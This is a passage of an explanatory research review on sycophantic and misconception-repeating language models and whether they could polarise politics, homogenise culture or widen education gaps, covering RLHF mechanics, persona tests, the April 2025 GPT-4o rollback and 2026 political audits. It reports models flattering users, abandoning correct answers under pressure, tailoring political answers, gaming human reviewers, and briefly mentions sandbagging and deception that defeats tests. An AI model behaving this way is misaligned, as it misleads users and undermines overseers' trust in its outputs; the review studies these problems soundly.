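# Flattering and misleading AI: effects on polarisation, cultural sameness and the gap between educated and less educated users

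## What flattery, imitation and the three effects mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look things up, draft essays and ask for advice. Researchers have found that the models often agree with the user and repeat mistakes common in human writing, and that some have answered less accurately when the user appeared less educated. Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* (2023) that these tendencies could push political groups apart and open a divide between people with and without a college education. A related worry is that people who consult the same few models will come to write and think more alike.

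### How a language model learns

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a great many adjustments, the model can reproduce grammar, facts, styles and arguments, since all of these help to predict text.

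The sentence a model finds most likely is true when most writers got the fact right, but it may be false when many got it wrong. Park and colleagues give the example of the mistaken belief that cracking your knuckles can lead to arthritis, which language models have repeated because people repeat it. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can also become more probable than the correct one when the correct fact is rare in the training text or when writers express it inconsistently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that if a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will lead it to produce some of the incorrect ones.

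The second stage is preference training, and its usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

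where r is the score. The higher A scores relative to B, the closer this probability comes to 1. Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with.

The formula has no term for whether A is true. Raters may care a great deal about truth, but they can reward it only where they recognise it. Park and colleagues describe an early OpenAI experiment in which human reviewers used a camera view to judge a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the reviewers approved.

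Agreement can win approval in a similar way. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) describes how raters must reduce many considerations to a single choice between responses, and how they tend to mistake agreement with the user's stated position for quality. Scoring can also reward confidence. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" favours guessing, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the point to reward models, which can score a plausible fabrication above an honest admission of ignorance.

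How much of the flattery comes from preference training is less clear than this account suggests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of flattery grow stronger after RLHF, but that earlier work had not established whether the reward model, the optimisation method or both were responsible. By contrast, Park and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which more reinforcement learning did not increase flattery, while larger models showed more of it. They took this as a hint that flattery might be a sophisticated form of imitation. Preference training and imitation can both contribute, since the training text contains many examples of people agreeing with each other.

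### Sycophancy and imitation

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it more briefly as "excessive agreement or flattery". It is hard to decide what counts as excessive, because a model should agree with a user who is correct, and a kind reply to a grieving user may be appropriate.

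*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-description; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined or omitting a relevant alternative. Suppose a user asks which shares to buy "since the market always recovers within a year". A reply that only lists shares is sycophantic by this rule, even though it contains no praise and never says the user is right. A warm reply would not be sycophantic if it corrected the premise. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is uncertain how consistently different annotators would apply it.

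*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a stricter test for questions with a known answer. It defines sycophantic agreement as a response that matches the user's claim when that claim is wrong. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, to exclude errors caused by missing knowledge. It treats sycophantic praise, where the model flatters the user directly, as a separate behaviour.

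Political questions often have no agreed answer, so researchers look at whether the model's position changes with the user's apparent politics. If it does, its answers are less balanced. They often use a persona test, in which they give a model the same question with different descriptions of the user and compare the answers.

Germani and Spitale (2026) object to the word "sycophancy" in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, because a sycophant flatters to gain something and, they argue, language models have no interests to advance. They prefer "complacent", and would reserve "sycophantic" for developers who deliberately exploit agreement to keep users comfortable. Their proposal would rightly place responsibility on developers, but it changes little about the measurements, which concern how readily a model accepts what the user says. "Sycophancy" remains the common term in the research literature,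 and it need not imply a motive.

A model imitates when it reproduces the errors, views and styles that are common in its training text. A sycophantic answer varies with the user, so two people who disagree may each hear that they are right, whereas a model that imitates a common misconception can repeat it to both of them. Sycophancy therefore comes up mainly in arguments about polarisation, and imitation in arguments about cultural sameness.

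Giving less accurate answers to users who appear less educated has features of both imitation and sycophancy. Park and colleagues class it as imitation, because a question full of typing errors resembles text that poorer answers tend to follow, but its effect, like that of sycophancy, varies with the user. Researchers in 2022 called it "sandbagging". That word now more often means deliberate underperformance on a test, as in the 2025 survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues, also titled *AI Deception*. Describing the behaviour as "worse answers for less educated users" avoids the confusion.

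### Whether flattery counts as deception

Park and colleagues treat both sycophancy and imitation as forms of deception, which they define as regularly causing others to believe false things for the sake of an outcome other than truth. The outcome might be winning a game, pleasing a user or matching a body of text. The traditional definition is narrower, because it requires a deceiver to intend to produce a particular belief in someone and to believe that it would be false (Tarsney, 2024, *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*).

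On the traditional view, a system that does not represent what the user believes cannot be trying to change those beliefs, so "deception" is the wrong word for what it does. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) examines whether models that can recognise false beliefs in others can also induce them. Language Log's *AI deception?*, a commentary on two papers about lying by language models, criticises such work for attributing intentions to chatbots without any serious discussion of the philosophical problems.

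Park and colleagues anticipate the objection, conceding that strategic deception is the standard case and that a flattering or imitating system may not "know" that it is spreading falsehoods. But they argue that all these behaviours carry connected risks and call for similar remedies. They say that strict regulation could cover every kind, and that an "AI lie detector", which compares a system's output with its internal representation of the truth, might catch flattery as well as strategic deception.

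The claim about remedies is the weaker half of this reply. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, separate levels of deception with examples from animals and people. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure sycophancy in a model's ordinary behaviour and then change the training to reduce it. A strategically deceptive system might work out that it was being tested and defeat that method, so detectors matter more for such systems. Imitation is a further problem for lie detectors because a model that has absorbed a popular error may contain no more accurate belief for the detector to find.

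The claim about harm is easier to defend. A person who leaves a conversation with a false belief is equally mistaken whether or not the system planned it. Several later definitions therefore focus on effects. Chen and colleagues call a signal deceptive when it leads the receiver to form a belief and then take an action that is reasonable given that belief and stands to benefit the sender. They aim to avoid any claim about intention, although one of their conditions still compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* treats deception as a matter of degree along five dimensions, including skill and awareness of the situation.

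Tarsney's alternative is the most useful for political opinion. He counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse after seeing all the relevant information and having enough time to think. By this definition, a selection of true facts can be deceptive, and so can a one-sided answer on a question of values, where it would be hard to show that anyone had come to believe something false. Calling a system deceptive in the broad sense makes no claim about what it intends, and researchers can determine whether flattering answers divide people without deciding what else counts as deception.

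### Polarisation, homogenisation and the education gap

Polarisation is a growing distance between the opinions or choices of groups that began on different sides. A simple measure is the difference between the group averages. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and opponents average 30 and supporters 70, a gap of 40 points. If conversations with a chatbot move the averages to 25 and 75, the gap grows to 50. In experiments on polarisation, researchers usually sort participants by initial leaning, the side they say they favour before talking to a model.

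Attitude extremity, unlike polarisation, is how far one person's view lies from the midpoint of the scale. Both rise in the example, but extremity can rise without polarisation. If two groups already favour a policy, with averages of 60 and 80, and each moves up by 10 points, views become more extreme on average while the gap between the groups stays at 20.

Disagreement about issues is also different from affective polarisation, the term political scientists use for dislike of the other side. They often measure this dislike by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party. Someone can hold moderate views on taxation and still despise the people who vote the other way. A chatbot that endorses a user's view on taxes might affect disagreement, while one that validates complaints about political opponents might affect dislike, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

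Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of styles, ideas or beliefs across people. Researchers can measure it as the average similarity between pairs of texts or views. Software commonly converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning or style, then compares the lists. If three essays have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3. If the same writers use a chatbot and the average rises to 0.6, their essays have become more alike, even if the chatbot improved each one. Two essays can share a style and defend opposite conclusions, so the result depends on which features the software compares. Homogenisation and polarisation can occur together, when members of each camp grow more alike and the camps move apart.

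The education gap is the difference in accurate knowledge or useful results between more and less educated users. If the more educated group answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and the less educated group 60%, the gap is 20 points. Both accuracies need to be reported with the gap, because it would halve if they rose to 90% and 80%, but also if the more educated group fell to 70% and the other group stayed at 60%. A persona test can measure a separate gap, in how well models answer each group, which can differ from the gap in what people know. A model could answer everyone equally well and still widen the gap in knowledge if educated people used it more or asked it better questions.

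### Three levels of evidence

Evidence on these effects concerns what models say, how a conversation affects a person, or how a population changes. Studies of model behaviour send prompts to a model and score the replies, often without a human user. Experiments on people measure participants' views or knowledge after a conversation and compare them with other participants'. Population studies would follow groups or whole societies over months or years.

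Cheng and colleagues studied two of these levels in one paper. At the level of output, they found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human respondents did. They then tested the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants, and found that even one interaction with a sycophantic model reduced participants' willingness to take responsibility.

The separate experiments were needed because flattering text may not persuade anyone. A reader may recognise the flattery and discount it, or may already be so sure of a view that agreement doesn't strengthen it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive the responses. Persona tests can also use unrealistic prompts, since few people begin a conversation by stating their education and party.

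The choice of comparison group affects what an experiment can show. Suppose participants who talk to a flattering chatbot end up 5 points more extreme than participants who talk to a critical one. The flattering chatbot may have made its users more extreme, or the critical one may have made its users more moderate. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by adding a no-AI control, a group that decides or answers without talking to a model.

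Estimating the effect on a population from the effect on individuals requires knowing how many people have such conversations and how long the effects last. Suppose one conversation widens the gap between two political groups by 4 points, one person in ten on each side has such a conversation, and a quarter of the effect lasts. The gap in the population then widens by 4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.1 points. Repeated conversations could add up to much more. But if they replace talk with like-minded friends who would have agreed just as readily, the net effect might be zero. If opinions move apart while chatbot use rises, researchers still need a comparison that separates the effect of chatbots from the effects of news coverage, elections and social media before they can attribute the change to chatbots.

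## How language models were found to tailor answers to the user, 2022 to 2026

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) made the first large measurements of tailoring, using language models to write test questions in bulk. Their paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, includes two persona tests, one of political opinion and one of accuracy.

### The persona tests of 2022

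In the political test, as Park and colleagues describe it, the model read a short biography of the user and then a political question. The biography gave demographic details but never the user's opinion on the question itself. Models tended to voice the opinion one would expect from a person with that background, for example by supporting gun control when the user was a Democrat. An invented pair of prompts shows the design:

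- "I'm a 34-year-old teacher in Portland and I volunteer for the Democratic Party. Should the government make it harder to buy a gun? (A) Yes (B) No"
- "I'm a 61-year-old rancher in Wyoming and I've voted Republican all my life. Should the government make it harder to buy a gun? (A) Yes (B) No"

If a model picks A for the teacher and B for the rancher, and its answers differ similarly across many such pairs, the biographies must be causing the difference.

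The accuracy test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Perez and colleagues described some users as "very educated" and others as "very uneducated", and the models answered the second group less accurately. Because the questions have correct answers, the drop in accuracy can't be explained as tact or respect for another point of view. Other researchers have since tested newer models for the same behaviour.

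Park and colleagues suspected imitation because, in the political test, larger models tailored their answers more and additional reinforcement learning did not increase the tailoring. Such imitation would begin in pretraining. A model that predicts text well will have learned that a lifelong Republican rancher probably opposes gun control, so it is likely to express that opinion when it continues a text that begins with the rancher's biography. Larger models predict text better, so they learn more of these associations, and preference training may have little to add.

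Not every study has found a link with model size. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, compared 21 models and found no significant linear relation between a model's size and how far its political answers moved towards the user (R² = 0.044, so size accounted for about 4% of the variation). The models came from different developers and used different training methods, which could hide an effect of size within a single family of models.

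The 2022 tests used unrealistic introductions and multiple-choice answers, and the models had been trained on preferences for helpfulness alone. So it was unclear whether the assistants people actually used would behave the same way.

### Five assistants and four tasks

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on four tasks, mostly with free-form answers.

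In the first task, assistants commented on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. The researchers added a phrase such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument" to the prompt and had GPT-4 judge whether this made the comments more positive. The assistants praised the same text more when the user said they liked it and criticised it more when the user said they disliked it.

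In the second task, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised when challenged and changed its answer to India.

The third task added a hint to a factual question. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2's accuracy fell the most, and GPT-4 was the most robust. For the fourth task, the researchers wrote 300 prompts that credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poet, using only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly. The assistants often repeated the error, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

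Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some deference is reasonable, because a user who objects may know something. This reason applies more to the second task than to the others. A guess that the user says they are unsure about is weak evidence, and a user's liking for an argument is no evidence that it is good.

### From raters' choices to a model's habits

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the human choices in pairs not used to fit it.

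Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Each feature had only a small effect, changing the chance that people preferred an answer by at most about 6%.

Reward models learn from such choices, and the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had learned some of the same preference. When Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of reply also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This was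 a severe test of the crowdworkers, because they had no internet access and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Optimisation can turn a small bias in the scores into a large one in behaviour. In the standard mathematical idealisation, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* sets out, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(β × r),

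where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that raters pick the agreeing answer in 56 of 100 comparisons. Under the usual formula for preferences, the agreeing answer then scores about 0.24 higher. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 24% of the time. With β = 10, it agrees 74% of the time. If the raters had instead picked the correction in 56 of 100 comparisons, the same strong optimisation would have cut agreement to about 2%.

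Optimising answers against a reward model can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher, and Sharma and colleagues saw both effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes became more common. But when they generated up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the model repeated users' mistakes and went along with suggested wrong answers less often. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining or the early training on example answers had already contributed to it. They still fault the reward model, because a score that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away, and it did not.

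According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight, e^(β × r), than its corrections. Here r is an answer's reward score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few large wins for corrections can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. Training also changes little if the original model almost always gives the same answer, because there are few alternatives to promote.

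To measure how often agreeing with the user earns a higher reward, researchers took factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for about 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several generated replies increased sycophancy on these prompts and decreased it on the rest.

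If training makes a model more agreeable on some prompts and less agreeable on others, the average may hardly move. That would help to explain why Perez and colleagues found no increase in sycophancy from reinforcement learning, even though Sharma and colleagues found that raters reward agreement. The explanation is tentative, because the later experiment used factual errors and Perez's test used political questions, where disagreeing with the user does not correct an error. One model in the later experiment also became more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

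Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how much raters are to blame. Working at Meta, they scored answers in three preference datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In hh-rlhf, which Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, which is where a good rater should favour it.

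The datasets varied most on mistaken claims about moral and personal matters, where the difference in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that bias should be greatest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. This would fit part of the pattern, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. But the overall difference was slightly larger in hh-rlhf than in Chatbot Arena, so the conjecture can't be the whole explanation.

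Sycophancy may also come from the language models that developers use, alongside human raters, to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with graders that followed these instructions, and trained it separately with graders that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first set of models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second with 36.9%. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. When the researchers used 20 values chosen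 at random, they found gaps in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that changed its preference training, and withdrew the update within days. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea a user proposed, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

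OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training. OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

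OpenAI's tests before the release did not measure sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. After seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

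Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with quantitative results.

The episode is consistent with the view that people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and that training on this approval makes models more agreeable. It involved a product that, by OpenAI's count, had 500 million weekly users. How much the thumbs-up signal contributed remains uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Users' favourable reaction before launch is firmer evidence, because it shows that people may like a sycophantic model at first and that a company relying on their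 ratings can miss the problem.

### What a user profile changes

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested for a similar effect in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages as invented users, each containing a claim that a model might wrongly accept, and compared the replies with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user.

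A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the effect did not come just from having a profile in the prompt. A long conversation about science and mathematics reduced agreement by 1.45 points, while a long conversation with personal content raised it by roughly 2, even when that content was about someone else. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

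Individual models differed widely from the average. The matched profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. Without any profile, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Also without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

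### Political audits in 2026

In 2026, researchers returned to politics with current models and larger studies. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Vanderbilt University, examined ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers had language models play users with different political outlooks and hold conversations of several turns with the chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from how the users talked.

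Both chatbots changed how much they agreed with and validated users, which news sources they recommended, and how confidently they stated the same facts, depending on the user's inferred politics. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. *AI Pandering* also reports that the effect appeared early in a conversation and was strongest for users with extreme views, and that the chatbots sometimes went as far as encouraging users to take political action.

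The change in confidence is the most troubling of these results. If a chatbot tells one person that a vaccine is certainly safe and another that its safety is uncertain, at least one of them gets a less accurate picture of the evidence. By contrast, a chatbot that suggests a conservative magazine to one person and a progressive one to another may only be serving their tastes. The figure of 60 to 90% is harder to interpret because it counts conversations in which the chatbot moved towards the user's position. These could include very small movements, and a chatbot whose position drifted at random would also move towards the user some of the time.

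Soares and colleagues, at the University of Campinas in Brazil, used a simpler design that makes the size of the shift easier to measure. They started with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics, eight on each of seven topics. Three language models wrote the candidate statements, and three others all had to agree on which statement in a pair was left-wing and which was right-wing. Then 21 models rated every statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" under three conditions: with no information about the user, after an instruction that the user identified with the left, and after an instruction that the user identified with the right. The procedure, conducted in Portuguese, produced 47,376 responses.

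The researchers combined the ratings into an index from −4, where a model fully endorses the left-wing statements and rejects the right-wing ones, to +4, where it does the reverse. With no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored on the left half of the scale. When given the user's political side, all 21 shifted towards it, and most crossed to the right half for a right-wing user. These shifts were often larger than the differences between models that had no information about the user. They were largest on the economy and security, and smaller on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice.

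Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast shifted a great deal, while Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed comparatively close to their starting points. But a small shift does not necessarily mean good judgement, because a model that flatters all users equally by endorsing both sides of every pair will also score near zero on the index. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was.

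The Brazilian study has an obvious weakness. It told the model the user's political side in an instruction and allowed only a rating in reply, so the model may have treated the instruction as a request to answer from that side. The Vanderbilt study avoided this problem because its users only hinted at their politics over several turns. The two studies have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction, so together they are stronger evidence that political tailoring is real than either is alone.

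Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed 16 million responses about elections and concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering" (Fortune, 2025). They described a trade-off between responding to what a user wants and staying neutral about an election. One of them, Cen, suggested that chatbots should begin with a fairly generic answer, let the conversation develop from there, and avoid personalised responses. A new MIT-led project is documenting how the major systems answer questions about elections. The New York Times covered it in September 2026 under the headline claim that answers can vary by user. MIT News quotes one of the project's leaders, Chara Podimata, as saying that "we know relatively little" about how this information differs by demographic group, political identity and place.

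### Fixed leanings and smaller shifts

Other audits measure a chatbot's political leaning regardless of the user. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. A chatbot with a fixed leaning gives left-wing and right-wing users the same answer, so any harm is closer to homogenisation than to polarisation.

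A Financial Times comparison goes further against the idea that chatbots echo their users. According to the news site Hvylya, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots against tens of thousands of real responses to questions about policy and society, and concluded that every major one nudges people towards more moderate views. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. If chatbots do pull people on both sides towards the middle, they would narrow political divisions. This is a second-hand account of a newspaper's analysis, and showing that the nudge changes anyone's mind would take an experiment on people.

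A model can have a fixed leaning and still tailor its answers to the user. In the Brazilian results, most models were left of centre by default, and all of them shifted to suit the user. The default may itself include some tailoring. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) reports experiments with standard questionnaires, including the Political Compass Test and the Pew Political Typology, and concludes that such audits partly record how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking. For example, a model that associates these questionnaires with left-leaning researchers may give more left-leaning answers to them than it would give to most users. A prompt that doesn't describe the user would then not be quite neutral, and tests that use one as a baseline may misjudge how far a model moves towards each side.

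The clearest evidence of little tailoring comes from individual models. GPT-4 was the best at resisting users' wrong suggestions in 2023, and Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed its answers in response to matched profiles in 2026. Neither result comes from a test of political opinion alone, but both suggest that developers can reduce tailoring substantially without making a model useless. No audit described so far found that all the major chatbots were free of political tailoring.

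### What simulated users cannot show

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real ones. A language model playing a committed conservative may drop political hints in every message, while a real conservative asking about vaccine safety may give no sign of their politics. Bisbee and colleagues found the strongest effects for extreme users, so their range of 60 to 90% depends partly on which users they simulated.

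Simulated users may also fail to behave as their designers intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message around one tactic, such as flattery or emotional pressure, then had two other models identify the tactics without seeing the labels. Both models detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of the messages, but both judged it the main one in only 23.3%. The researchers describe their profile experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such agreement with users happens in ordinary use.

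The setting also differed from ordinary use, because Soares and colleagues sent their prompts directly to the models, with no memory, no earlier conversation and none of the features of a commercial chatbot. A chatbot writing several paragraphs can add caveats and counterarguments that an answer on a five-point scale cannot include. But a commercial chatbot may have far more information about its user than one line about whether they are on the left or right.

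Tests with simulated users can't show whether an answer would persuade a real person. A real person might discount the flattery, or ask for the other side's best argument, which a model that follows the user's wishes would supply. Audits of answers can't measure how common either reaction is.

Records of real conversations would help resolve some of these doubts because they show how people really write. Bisbee and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to test whether chatbots also adopt the user's framing outside their simulations. But conservatives and progressives seldom ask the same question in the same words, so differences in the chatbot's answers may be due to differences in the questions.

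## The 2023 argument that deceptive AI would divide society

In a 2023 preprint, published in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024, Park and colleagues used the early findings on tailored answers to predict how chatbots would change society. They call these changes "structural effects", meaning changes that build up as AI systems play a larger part in people's lives. They discuss them separately from people's deliberate use of AI to deceive and from the risk that AI systems escape human control.

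Park and colleagues list four structural effects. False beliefs could persist, political groups could move further apart, people could hand over more decisions to AI (which they call enfeeblement), and businesses could become more deceptive as they take advice from deceptive systems. They treat the divide between educated and less educated users as part of polarisation and give it one short paragraph. The divide is not among the effects listed in their executive summary.

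### What had evidence in 2023

Three of the predictions, on polarisation, education and common errors, follow the same steps: models behave in a certain way, more people come to rely on them, and those people's beliefs change. By 2023 researchers had evidence about the models' behaviour, but Park and colleagues cited no studies of the effects on people's beliefs.

| Step in the argument | Evidence cited in 2023 |
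|---|---|
| Models voice the politics they infer from a user's biography | The persona test by Perez and colleagues |
| Such answers make users' politics more extreme | None |
| Models answer less accurately when told that the user is uneducated | A second persona test by Perez and colleagues |
| Typing errors and poor grammar have the same effect | None; a conjecture from patterns in written text |
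| The beliefs and values of the two groups move apart | None |
| Models repeat common misconceptions | TruthfulQA results, including GPT-4's |
| Users adopt these misconceptions and keep them | None |

Park and colleagues argue that as more people use chatbots for search and writing, "their pre-existing political affiliations may become more extreme". But a Democrat who gets the usual Democratic answer on gun control may not change her views at all, unless the chatbot offers arguments new to her or takes a stronger position than hers. If she used it instead of a fiercely partisan website, her views could even become more moderate.

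The prediction about education depends on further assumptions. Real users seldom describe themselves as "very uneducated", so models would have to infer this from spelling and grammar, as Park and colleagues suggest they could. Less educated users would then have to believe the worse answers they received and not find better ones elsewhere.

The argument's last step, from facts to values, is the weakest. A person can get more of TruthfulQA's questions wrong without holding different values. Later work supports the claim about models better than the claim about society. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models on two datasets and found more undesirable behaviour towards users with weaker English or less education. They measured the models' answers, so their results don't show what happens to users' beliefs.

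Park and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered fewer than 60% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly. They expect people to use chatbots as search engines and encyclopedias, which would "lock in" common errors. They contrast chatbots with Wikipedia, where human editors check the facts. Their prediction applies only if models continue to repeat the errors. It also needs a comparison with what users would believe without the model. A model that is right 60% of the time could mislead an expert but help someone who would otherwise be right 40% of the time.

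Sycophancy could also make errors harder to remove. Park and colleagues suggest that people may be less likely to check a claim that pleases them, but they cite no test of this.

Among the structural effects, they cite only one experiment on AI users, which concerns enfeeblement. People followed a confident but untrustworthy chess program even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one. This shows that a program's confidence can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The result may not apply to political conversations, however, because people usually come to those with opinions of their own, whereas a chess player may be unable to tell which of two moves is better.

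Researchers have since tested some of the missing steps. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* describes an experiment in which 589 participants judged news headlines. Deceptive explanations written by AI increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a system that only labelled the headlines wrongly. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible. The experiment supports the claim that a model's false statements can change beliefs, but its explanations were deceptive by design, whereas Park and colleagues worried about errors models make in ordinary use. The 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that flattery can affect how people handle personal conflicts, but not that it affects their politics.

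### From common errors to cultural sameness

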